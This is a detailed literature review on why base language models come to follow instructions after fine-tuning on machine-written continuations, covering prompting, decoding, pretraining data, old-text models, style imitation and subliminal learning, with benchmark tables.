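In Xie and colleagues' web-text experiment, fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score from 3.73 to 7.29. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the untuned model averaged 6.10 over both turns of the benchmark. The two studies may differ in model version and prompt layout, but taken at face value, changing two decoding settings improved the score two thirds as much as fine-tuning did.

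If Xie and colleagues used MT-Bench's normal settings, fine-tuning may have helped partly by making the model less sensitive to random sampling. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the continuations at temperature 0, so they should be more predictable than human prose. Training on them could concentrate the base model's probabilities on fewer tokens, so that it samples a bad token less often. Comparing the untuned and tuned models at temperature 0 would show how much of the gain remains without random sampling.

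Good settings alone are not enough. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, both untuned models won only about 3% of the time, even with the repetition penalty. One example in the prompt raised this to 12% for Mistral-7B and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and ten examples raised it to about 15% for both. Answers that a judge scores 6 out of 10 can still lose almost every direct comparison with a strong model.

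### Where prompting falls short of tuning

On MT-Bench, URIAL came close to official tuning mainly with some of the older models that Lin and colleagues had used:

| Base model | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B, first version | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

OpenAI gave the researchers access to GPT-4's base model, which scored 7.96 on the first questions but only 5.04 on the follow-up questions. Each of URIAL's examples has only one request and one answer, which may explain why the prompt works badly in longer conversations. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-up questions rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the official tuned version's 7.73.

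The official versions were trained on far more data than a prompt can hold, so the researchers also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. On the first questions, Mistral-7B did about equally well with either method up to 50 examples. Fine-tuning kept improving beyond that, while prompting had levelled off after 10 to 30. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better when there were few examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best result.

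Fine-tuning and prompting differed more clearly on follow-up questions. Fine-tuning on more of these examples improved the second-turn scores, even though none of the examples had a second turn. Putting more of them in the prompt lowered those scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prompted model sticks too closely to the style of its examples. Fine-tuning seems to change the model more generally, which also helps in conversations unlike the training data.

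### A few words from a smaller model

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a small tuned model to guide a large base model. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small model then supplies one word, and the base model continues from there. This works because base models tend to be uncertain where tuning makes a difference. In one test, the base model's top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions where the tuned model's choice was outside the base model's top three.

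These are the average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Models (large and small) | Large base | Small tuned | Both together | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In one problem, 43 children try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. Llama-2-70B immediately answered that 21 did not make it. When the small model supplied openings such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", the large model worked through the problem and reached the right answer, 17. The result for the quadratic equation in the web-text experiment also changed with the kind of text.

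The method is weaker evidence about base models than the three rules are. The small model has had full instruction tuning, receives the request and determines when the answer ends, so it could supply much of the instruction-response mapping. With Gemma-2, the small model alone did far better than the large base model alone. But the small model can't have supplied everything, because the two models together did better than either one alone in all three model families. On a task that involves joining the last letters of words, the two Gemma models solved 6.7% and 4.7% of the problems separately and 86% together.

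### Transcripts and steering vectors

A method that takes even less work is to present the request as part of a document in which an answer would naturally follow. For example, the conversation prompt that Thomas used with Qwen3-0.6B-Base opens with a line about a transcript and a very intelligent, helpful bot. The prompt failed with all four sizes of GPT-2, a model family from 2019. When asked for a synonym of "bright", the largest GPT-2 replied with question marks. The Qwen model, which is less than half that size but was trained on far more text, answered "illumination".

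The model then wrote the user's next question and answered it too. Its definitions of reality and fiction were its reply to a question it had made up. The transcript got the model to answer, but not to stop after one answer. Stopping there requires a rule, fine-tuning or a program that cuts off the output.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activations with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they add to them while the model is writing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant persona of language models to a single direction in activation space. This direction also appears to encode traits of the character types the persona draws on. Certain prompts and some ordinary conversations can move a model away from the assistant end. If one direction accounts for much of the persona, quite different kinds of fine-tuning could push a base model along it, which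 would help explain why so many of them work. But the existence of the direction doesn't show that training on continuations pushes a model along it.

### Whether fine-tuning takes the same route

Rules, prompts and nudges show that it is easy to get a base model to answer, but not how training on GPT-4 Turbo's continuations does so. The training might make endings more probable and repetition less so, much as the three rules do, or it might teach the model a chat model's whole style of writing.

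Zhao and colleagues found some direct evidence that prompting and fine-tuning work differently. For 25 requests with good answers, they measured how much each method changed Mistral-7B's predictions for every token of the answers. The URIAL prompt changed the predictions for the first few tokens but left the later ones almost the same as the base model's. Fine-tuning on three examples changed the predictions throughout the answer, and fine-tuning on 4,000 changed them more. Yet with small numbers of examples, the two methods had produced equally good first answers.

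A likely reason is that a prompt only has to get an answer started. After the first few tokens, the answer itself indicates what kind of text the base model is writing. Fine-tuning changes the weights for every token, whether or not the change is needed. The measurement doesn't distinguish later changes that improve the answers from those that only raise the probability of a token the model would have chosen anyway.

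Steering can also fail where fine-tuning succeeds. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examined backtracking, in which a reasoning model breaks off and reconsiders an earlier step. A vector computed from the base model's activations reliably caused backtracking in the fine-tuned reasoning model, but neither this vector nor one computed from the reasoning model caused it in the base model. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to act on a representation that the base model already had.

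## Instruction-like text in the pretraining data

Response tuning, prompts and the three hand-written rules all rely on the base model's ability to match answers to requests. The model must have learned this in pretraining, either from ordinary text or from instruction data its developers included. If it learned from ordinary text, almost any large language model should follow instructions once something makes answers probable. If it learned from instruction data, it has already had a mild form of instruction tuning, and it is much less surprising that fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's continuations was enough to make it follow instructions.

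### Requests and answers in ordinary text

An and colleagues suggest that base models may learn how responses relate to instructions from question threads on Stack Exchange, a common source of pretraining text. Many other web pages have a similar structure. A how-to page names a task in its title and gives the steps below, and an exam paper may come with its answers. People have also posted many conversations with ChatGPT since late 2022.

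Next-token prediction gives a model a reason to learn from such pages. If a recipe stands under the title "Tiramisu", using the title lowers the model's loss on the recipe by

log p(recipe | title) − log p(recipe)

where p(recipe) is the probability that the model would give the recipe without the title. The saving can be large, because the title rules out nearly every other dish. A model can therefore learn to match answers to requests without any signal that one of the two texts is a request.

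It is hard to measure how much text of this kind a corpus contains. GPT-4o flagged so few of the untouched web articles as instructional that every flag could be an error. But even a tiny share of a pretraining corpus can be a lot of text. *Instruction Pre-Training* (Cheng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used 200 million web texts (about 100 billion tokens) for a small pretraining run. If one in ten thousand of those texts paired a request with its answer, the model would see 20,000 pairs, about twenty times as many as LIMA has. Some current corpora are a hundred times larger than the one used in that run.

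The comparison with LIMA has limits because a model sees LIMA's examples many times at the end of training, while instruction-response pairs in a pretraining corpus are scattered among other text. A search for commands and responses would also miss text such as a recipe under its title, which may teach the mapping from instruction to response just as well.

### Instruction data added on purpose

Developers can also add instruction data to the corpus themselves and still call the result a base model, because "base" usually means only that no separate fine-tuning stage followed. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023:

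- The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo explicitly included instruction data in pretraining.
- The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining datasets to look more like question answering and similar tasks.
- The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of pretraining data by testing many versions on benchmarks, which favours data that resemble the benchmarks.

The experiments on fine-tuning without instructions used models from several of these families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Thomas found no mention of instruction training in the documentation of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, but this is only weak evidence that its pretraining data contained no instructions, because the pretraining data of the first Qwen models did.

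### How test-like data distort comparisons

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much difference this kind of training makes. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, none of which had been fine-tuned according to its technical report, and divided them into models from before and after November 2023. They then fitted the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

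to the models' scores. A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the formula again. For the knowledge test MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K's word problems about 600,000 mathematics problems. In a separate experiment, they tried to recreate the newer models' lead by fine-tuning only the older models:

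| Comparison | Lead on MMLU (points) | Lead on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer over older models, after the same fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with fine-tuning over the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further fine-tuning of both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead over older models trained with the same amount of computation vanished once all the models had the same fine-tuning. Brief fine-tuning also gave older models a lead of about the same size. The newer models had probably already received similar training during pretraining, because a lead that came from more knowledge or better reasoning should have remained after the fine-tuning.

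ARC and HellaSwag, two more multiple-choice benchmarks, are normally scored by taking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the four options in the prompt and had the model pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models had a lead similar to their lead on MMLU. Because the questions were the same, this advantage came from practice with that kind of prompt.

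Pretraining compute also predicted the scores better after the fine-tuning than before. Pretraining seems to largely determine how much a model can do, while task-like data seem to determine how much of that ability shows up on a test, whether the model sees those data during pretraining or afterwards. This is consistent with the elicitation explanation, at least for multiple-choice questions. The evidence is less clear for mathematics, because training on 600,000 problems might teach a model some new skills.

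The same problem could affect comparisons in the web-text experiment. Fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's continuations raised Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score by nearly three times as many points as it raised Llama-2-7B's. Mistral-7B may be the better model, or its pretraining corpus may have contained more requests with answers. The corpus is not public, so nobody outside Mistral AI can check whether it did.

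### A base model without added instructions

The best available check is OLMo-7B-Feb2024, which Hewitt and colleagues used alongside Llama-2-7B because its developers have said publicly that they did not intentionally add instruction data. Response tuning worked about as well on OLMo as on Llama-2-7B, whereas it should have failed on OLMo if hidden instruction data were essential.

An and colleagues also got response tuning to work on OLMo-7B, but they rely on Hewitt and colleagues for the claim that the corpus contained no instruction data, so both checks depend on the same claim about the same model. That claim covers only deliberate additions, and a web crawl can also pick up forum threads, exam papers and chatbot transcripts. Later versions of OLMo don't avoid the problem, since Olmo 1.7 had instruction data in its pretraining.

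For the four models in their main experiments, An and colleagues argue instead that the pretraining data probably contained little text in the chat template they used, because the untuned models rarely gave acceptable answers. This is reasonable for that template, but instruction data can have any layout. A model that rarely gives good answers may also have seen requests with answers during pretraining, since a base model can learn how requests map to answers and still not answer.

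### Adding instructions to the corpus

A more direct approach is to change the pretraining corpus. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B to write requests and answers about a given text. They used this model to add about five such pairs to each of 40 million web texts, a fifth of their corpus. The 200 million pairs contained about 10 billion tokens. They then trained small models from scratch on either the changed or the original corpus, with the same total number of tokens.

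The changed corpus also contained the examples that had taught Mistral-7B to write the pairs, so a control group of models received the original corpus plus those examples only. These are the average scores on nine tests of knowledge, reading and common sense:

| Pretraining corpus | 500 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 45.1 | 48.6 |
| Web text and the examples used to train the pair-writing model | 44.4 | – |
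| Web text with added requests and answers | 46.6 | 49.7 |

The gains are small, and none of these tests measures whether a model answers an open request. The effect of the added request-and-answer pairs on later instruction tuning is more relevant. Cheng and colleagues instruction-tuned the two 500-million-parameter models, one pretrained on web text alone and the other on web text with the pairs, and tracked their MMLU scores. Both started at about 25%, the level of random guessing. The model pretrained with the pairs soon scored higher and kept improving. The researchers infer that it learned faster because its pretraining resembled instruction tuning.

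This seems to contradict Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning helped older models more, although those had presumably seen less task-like text. But the newer models in that study already scored well before fine-tuning and had less to gain, whereas neither of Cheng and colleagues' models had shown any ability on MMLU before fine-tuning.

If instructions in the corpus make ordinary instruction tuning quicker, they might also speed up training on continuations. A thousand continuations could then have such a large effect partly because the base model's pretraining data already contained many requests. Cheng and colleagues did not test this. The pairs they added were also narrow, since each request was about the text before it. A model could learn from them to look for an answer in a passage without learning to write a recipe from memory.

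### Models trained only on old text

Books and newspapers from before the Second World War include cookbooks, catechisms, letter-writing manuals and court testimony, so a model trained only on them can learn that answers follow questions without any web forums, chatbot transcripts or instruction datasets. Several groups have recently trained such models, mostly to study history or to test how well models can predict later events and discoveries.

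The largest is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They wanted to turn it into a conversation partner without using modern instruction data, and did so in three stages:

- They extracted requests and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and similar books, and fine-tuned the model on them in a simple chat format.
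- They had the model respond to newly written prompts, such as requests for a summary, and trained it towards the responses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred.
- They fine-tuned it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

During the second stage, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Before this stage, talkie had learned to converse only from old reference books, so the low starting score suggests that those books prepared it poorly to be an assistant, though Claude may also have marked it down for its old-fashioned style. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's feedback shaped the model in modern ways. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version came out of this stage "speaking in listicles", so a judge's feedback can apparently give a model a response format that was rare in its pretraining data.

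Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. For fine-tuning, they built a thousand responses out of old documents. Each response could contain only words from its source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote an instruction to fit each response, and people checked the results. Another thirty examples were longer dialogues, half from sources such as catechisms and Dickens, and half from parliamentary debates.

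Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on the 376 AlpacaEval prompts that do not require modern knowledge. It won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, which was trained on text from before 1900 and then fine-tuned on answers that a modern language model had written freely. So restricting the answers to historical vocabulary reduced performance only slightly. But GPT-1900 is a weak baseline because it has less than half as many parameters, and the comparison does not include TypewriterLM before fine-tuning.

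The models often failed to follow instructions exactly. On IFEval prompts suited to old models, GPT-1900 scored 15.4% and talkie 22.6% by one measure. The version of TypewriterLM fine-tuned on 1,030 examples did significantly worse than talkie on all four IFEval measures. Models trained on continuation data had a similar weakness.

### What fine-tuning brought out of the old models

A test of historical knowledge shows more clearly what fine-tuning changed. Luo and colleagues named events from Wikipedia's timelines and asked the models to explain each one and say when it happened. An LLM judge then checked whether an answer contained a correct detail that was not in the question, and, by a stricter standard, whether it also gave the right year. The first two columns are for events before each model's cutoff date, and the last is for events after it:

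| Model | Correct detail and year (%) | Correct detail (%) | Correct detail, later events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, untuned | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.3 |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| talkie, untuned | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| talkie, after all three stages | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.9 |

Fine-tuning TypewriterLM on about a thousand examples more than tripled the share of its answers with a correct detail. So few examples can hardly have taught the model about hundreds of events, which means the knowledge must have come from pretraining. Using 280 times as many examples did not raise the share further, although it helped the model give the right year. These results are clear signs of elicitation in a model that had seen almost no modern text.

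Talkie improved even more, but it had a lot of contact with Claude during training and could have learned some facts that way. The last column makes this less likely to be the main reason, because if talkie had learned much general history from Claude, it should also have known more about events after 1930.

To build their larger set of examples, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 1913 base model on their thousand seed examples in reverse, so that it would write an instruction for a given response. They kept 287,860 of the resulting pairs, which an LLM judge found coherent. In the Bayesian account of response tuning, a base model must already have a good estimate of p(instruction | response). A model trained on old books could evidently produce such instructions after a little fine-tuning, but assessing how good its estimate was requires knowing how many attempts the judge rejected.

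However, all the fine-tuning of these models paired requests with answers. The old books may have supplied the mapping from requests to answers, or the thousand pairs may have taught part of it. Response tuning on TypewriterLM would help distinguish these possibilities, and the necessary responses already exist.

### Limits of the old-text models

Neither model is completely free of modern text. Talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to a yearbook on mineral resources and the journal of the US House of Representatives, both of which began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. Official records like these are unlikely to teach a model to behave like a chatbot.

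Modern tests may also underrate these models, because requests in unfamiliar English are harder to answer even for a model that can follow instructions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions on timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of around 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern base model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

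Transcription errors also handicap models trained on old text. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A weak result from an old-text model could therefore be due to scanning errors and a small corpus rather than the absence of forum threads.

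For a fairer comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of talkie on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, although the two were close on language understanding and numeracy. talkie-lm's download page, *talkie 13b*, offers both base models. Fine-tuning each on the same responses, without instructions, would show whether web text gives a model a better instruction-response mapping than old books do, but not which part of the web is responsible.

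Comparing models with different cutoff dates could isolate the effect of chatbot transcripts. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced chat models trained only on data available before a fixed date, and Luo and colleagues mention several families of models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024. Models with cutoffs before ChatGPT's release can have been trained on forums and how-to pages but not on ChatGPT conversations. If response tuning worked as well on a model with a 2021 cutoff as on one with a 2024 cutoff, leaked transcripts could not be the main source of the mapping.

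## What text written by another model passes on

Pretraining may explain why a base model can match answers to requests, but not why GPT-4 Turbo's continuations brought this ability out and the original authors' did not, since both versions of the experiment started from the same pretrained models.

GPT-4 Turbo's prose probably explains more than the average web page, uses more lists and headings, and ends more neatly. It is probably also less varied and easier for another model to predict, and it may carry habits from GPT-4 Turbo's instruction tuning. Xie and colleagues didn't measure any of these properties in their continuations, so the evidence has to come from other experiments.

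Machine-written text is recognisable, but how easily depends on the kind of text. Laubrock applied an existing detector for AI-edited English to German texts. Given one AI text and one human text, it would rank them correctly 99% of the time for textbook summaries, 73% for newspaper segments and 57% for short chats. The cues were mostly ordinary features of vocabulary and style. If English news behaves similarly, GPT-4 Turbo's endings may differ from the originals in many small ways, none of them obvious.

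### Copying ChatGPT's style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, studied what a weaker model picks up from ChatGPT. They collected about 50,000 conversations that users shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of this text, computing the loss only on ChatGPT's side of the conversations.

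The tuned models stayed on task where the base models often had not. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The style of the answers changed quickly. The last column below compares ChatGPT with itself, using a second answer to the same prompt:

| Feature of the answers | LLaMA, untuned | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
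|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, where ChatGPT gave one | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Summary paragraph, where ChatGPT gave one | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

An explanatory style, lists and a rounded ending were therefore easy to pass on, but abilities were not. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the tuned model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was completely wrong.

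Training on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers raised the same model's score to 27. Some of that gain may also come from format, since the test requires an exact match and a chatty answer can fail it. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that a similar conflict between conversational training and the benchmarks caused the drop to 15.

The web-text experiment gave much the same pattern of high ratings from judges and flat scores on knowledge tests. But every example in the ChatGPT data was a request with its answer, so that study can't show that the style alone makes a model follow instructions, though it does show how far style can mislead a rater. Ratings stopped improving early as Gudibande and colleagues added data, and rose steadily only with the size of the base model. But in the web-text experiment, Llama-3-8B's Arena-Hard score was still climbing between 80,000 and 300,000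 continuations.

The models did learn to decline requests much as ChatGPT does, one habit that came from ChatGPT's own tuning. As a result, the more ChatGPT text they trained on, the less toxic their output became. The ChatGPT conversations presumably contained examples of refusals, which are rare in the endings of news stories.

### Text that the student finds easy to predict

Machine-written answers may also be better training material because they are more familiar to the model being trained. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned two chat models on about 1,000 problems at a time, with solutions written by people or by language models. They measured familiarity by perplexity, and solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were much more predictable to both models than solutions by people.

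These are the accuracies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained and tested on the same kind of problem:

| Solutions used for training | School word problems (%) | Algebra (%) | Common sense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 18.5 | 50.4 |
| Written by people | 43.4 | 20.6 | 68.0 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 59.7 | 30.2 | 72.2 |
| Written by GPT-4, with more steps | 57.4 | 23.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4's solutions in less predictable wording | 54.7 | 23.1 | 70.2 |
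| Mistral's own solutions, corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2 | 31.4 | 69.9 |

Asking GPT-4 for more steps made its solutions less useful, which counts against the common explanation that models spell out their reasoning in more detail. To test familiarity more directly, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own solutions and sorted the versions by Mistral's perplexity. On the word problems, the more predictable set had a perplexity of 2.20 and gave 60.0% accuracy, while the less predictable set had a perplexity of 5.58.

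For the last row, GPT-4 changed only the mistakes in Mistral's own solutions, so nearly all the wording was Mistral's. Training on these corrected solutions gave an average accuracy of 46.8% over these three tasks and two programming tests, the same as training on GPT-4's own solutions. A stronger model's style was therefore unnecessary, as long as the solutions were mostly right and in wording close to Mistral's own.

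Training on unfamiliar text could also make a model less accurate. Mistral's accuracy on the word problems fell from 41.3% to 26.4% after training on people's algebra solutions, but rose to 55.3% when it was trained on GPT-4's solutions instead.

These students had already been instruction-tuned, which may partly explain why chat models' prose was predictable to them. The less predictable paraphrases may also have been clumsier. But Harada and colleagues found a similar pattern in base models, where lower perplexity correlated with larger gains. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) is also consistent with this pattern. It reports that a version of Lucie tuned only on human-made instruction data did worse on some benchmarks than one tuned on templates and ChatGPT's output, though the two datasets differ in more than authorship.

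It may seem odd that a model learns most from text it already predicts well. The average loss on text from a source with distribution q is

average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where p is the model's distribution. H(q), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the source is even to someone who knows it perfectly. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions are from the source. Training can reduce only the divergence.

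Human web text has high entropy, so a base model's loss on it stays high, but pretraining has already made the model's divergence from it fairly small, which leaves little to learn. GPT-4 Turbo at temperature 0 almost always writes the same continuation for a given opening, so its text has close to zero entropy and nearly all of a student's loss on it is divergence. A student can therefore have a lower loss on GPT-4 Turbo's text than on human text and still have more to learn from it.

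Much of that divergence is in details that no student could predict, such as the name of an invented resident. The student can learn what the continuations have in common, including their predictability, which could make it less likely to sample a bad token. Nobody seems to have tested this by having the teacher regenerate the continuations at a higher temperature.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

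The teacher's text might also contain traces of its habits that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference for a certain animal, had it write data such as number sequences, and filtered out any reference to the animal. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer the same animal.

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by a shared starting point. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights and that tuning then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJδ, and

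δᵀ(JᵀJδ) = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the data are about. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights, because the same δ would have a different effect in the student's network. Neither GPT-4 nor Claude shares a base model with Llama or Mistral, so subliminal learning is a weak candidate for explaining the web-text result.

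Work from 2026 loosens this condition without removing it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small base models, varying what teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as a clear success if the student preferred the animal more than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Clear successes (%) | Median gain in those runs (points) |
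|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models does occur, but it is usually slight. With Pythia, the strongest transfer often took so much training that the student got worse at general language modelling. In a second set-up, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, and teacher-student pairs from the same model no longer had a consistent advantage. Xie and colleagues trained their students only on finished text, without those probabilities.

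A skill seems harder to pass on than a preference. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters raised the accuracy of a student with the same base model from about 27% to as much as 59.8%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%), although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task.

Ordinary language can pass a trait between model families more readily than numbers can. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a method that scores existing pairs of chosen and rejected answers by how much a hidden prompt strengthens a model's preference for the chosen one. Training on the high-scoring pairs passed the prompt's trait to four unrelated models. The selected answers may share a tone or a range of topics that any model can pick up. If GPT-4 Turbo's continuations pass on a trait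 in this way, the mechanism is close to learning a style.

The change of format between training and testing is another reason to doubt a hidden signal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that subliminal learning weakened or disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. (Tang and colleagues dispute the title's claim because they found transfer with full fine-tuning.) In the web-text experiment, the models trained on plain articles and answered MT-Bench's questions in a chat template, yet the training had a large effect.

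Xie and colleagues also compared these explanations in effect, because one of their weaker teachers was Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta tuned from the same base model they were training. If a hidden signal or familiar wording were the main cause, this teacher should have done best. It raised the MT-Bench score to only 4.59, compared with 5.12 for GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-7B-chat also writes much worse than GPT-4 Turbo, so the result does not exclude a small subliminal contribution, but the quality of the prose evidently mattered more than a shared base model.

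### Whether the student infers a helpful author

Web text has millions of authors, and knowing who is writing helps predict what comes next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and cites the hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate such personas. Marks, Lindsey and Olah extend this hypothesis to chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), proposing that later training brings out and refines one character, the Assistant.

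Applied to the web-text experiment, the idea is that the base model treats a text as the work of some author a:

p(text | opening) = Σₐ p(a | opening) × p(text | a, opening)

GPT-4 Turbo's continuations are more probable if the author is orderly, well informed and eager to explain. Fine-tuning could therefore lower the loss by making the model assign more probability to such authors in general. Since an author of this type answers requests, the base model would not need training examples of answers to start following instructions. Unlike an explanation based only on response format, this one implies that the model should also take on the author's other traits, such as caution or politeness.

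Base models seem to contain suitable characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues took the direction associated with the Assistant from two instruction-tuned models and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They had the base models complete phrases such as "My job is to". With the direction added, the completions more often described therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often a religious purpose. Models seem to learn the helpful human character in pretraining and the identity as an AI in later tuning.

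There is also evidence that plain prose can change such a character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on 8,000 short stories about people. In the stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. A second dataset swapped the two animals. After fine-tuning, the chat model Kimi-K2.6 copied the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of ordinary conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%.

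The stories passed on task preferences as well as phrases. In another experiment, the characters gave good advice about spreadsheets, and only their body language suggested whether they enjoyed it. Models trained on stories with reluctant characters later chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 66% for models trained on stories with keen ones.

The researchers repeated the bees-and-crows experiment with a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which they trained on the stories as plain documents. The results were largely the same, but the researchers first had to put sample dialogues in the prompt to get a helpful or a dismissive character to appear. The stories changed what a helpful character does but did not make that character the default, which the web-text result requires. The stories also show people asking for help and getting it, and most news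 articles do not.

Two other findings count against a strong version of this account. Laubrock found no single direction in the models' activations that separated AI text from human text across all three kinds of writing. Features that marked AI text in one collection could mark human text in another. A general representation of AI authorship is therefore unlikely to carry over from news stories to chat, though a student model might still detect a helpful writer. Llama-2-7B also learned to answer general requests from training on a few hundred well-known poems, which were not written by assistants. A base model can evidently start answering requests without inferring a helpful author from the prose.

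None of these studies trained a model on continuation data, and nobody appears to have measured whether such training moves a base model towards the Assistant end of the axis. The inferred-author explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### Web pages rewritten as requests and answers

In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues also use a language model to turn web pages into training data, but they add the instructions that Xie and colleagues left out. For two thirds of the examples in their method, WebR, the model invents a request to rewrite a page, for example as a 200-word summary with headings, and then carries it out. For the rest, it guesses a question that the page could answer, writes its own answer and improves it using the page.

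For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also paired guessed requests with the original text of the pages, a method known as backtranslation. All the datasets below have 100,000 examples, and the IFEval column gives the share of prompts whose requirements were all met:

| Training data for Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1.78 | 16.26 |
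| Backtranslation | 5.24 | 2.81 | 3.74 | 26.85 |
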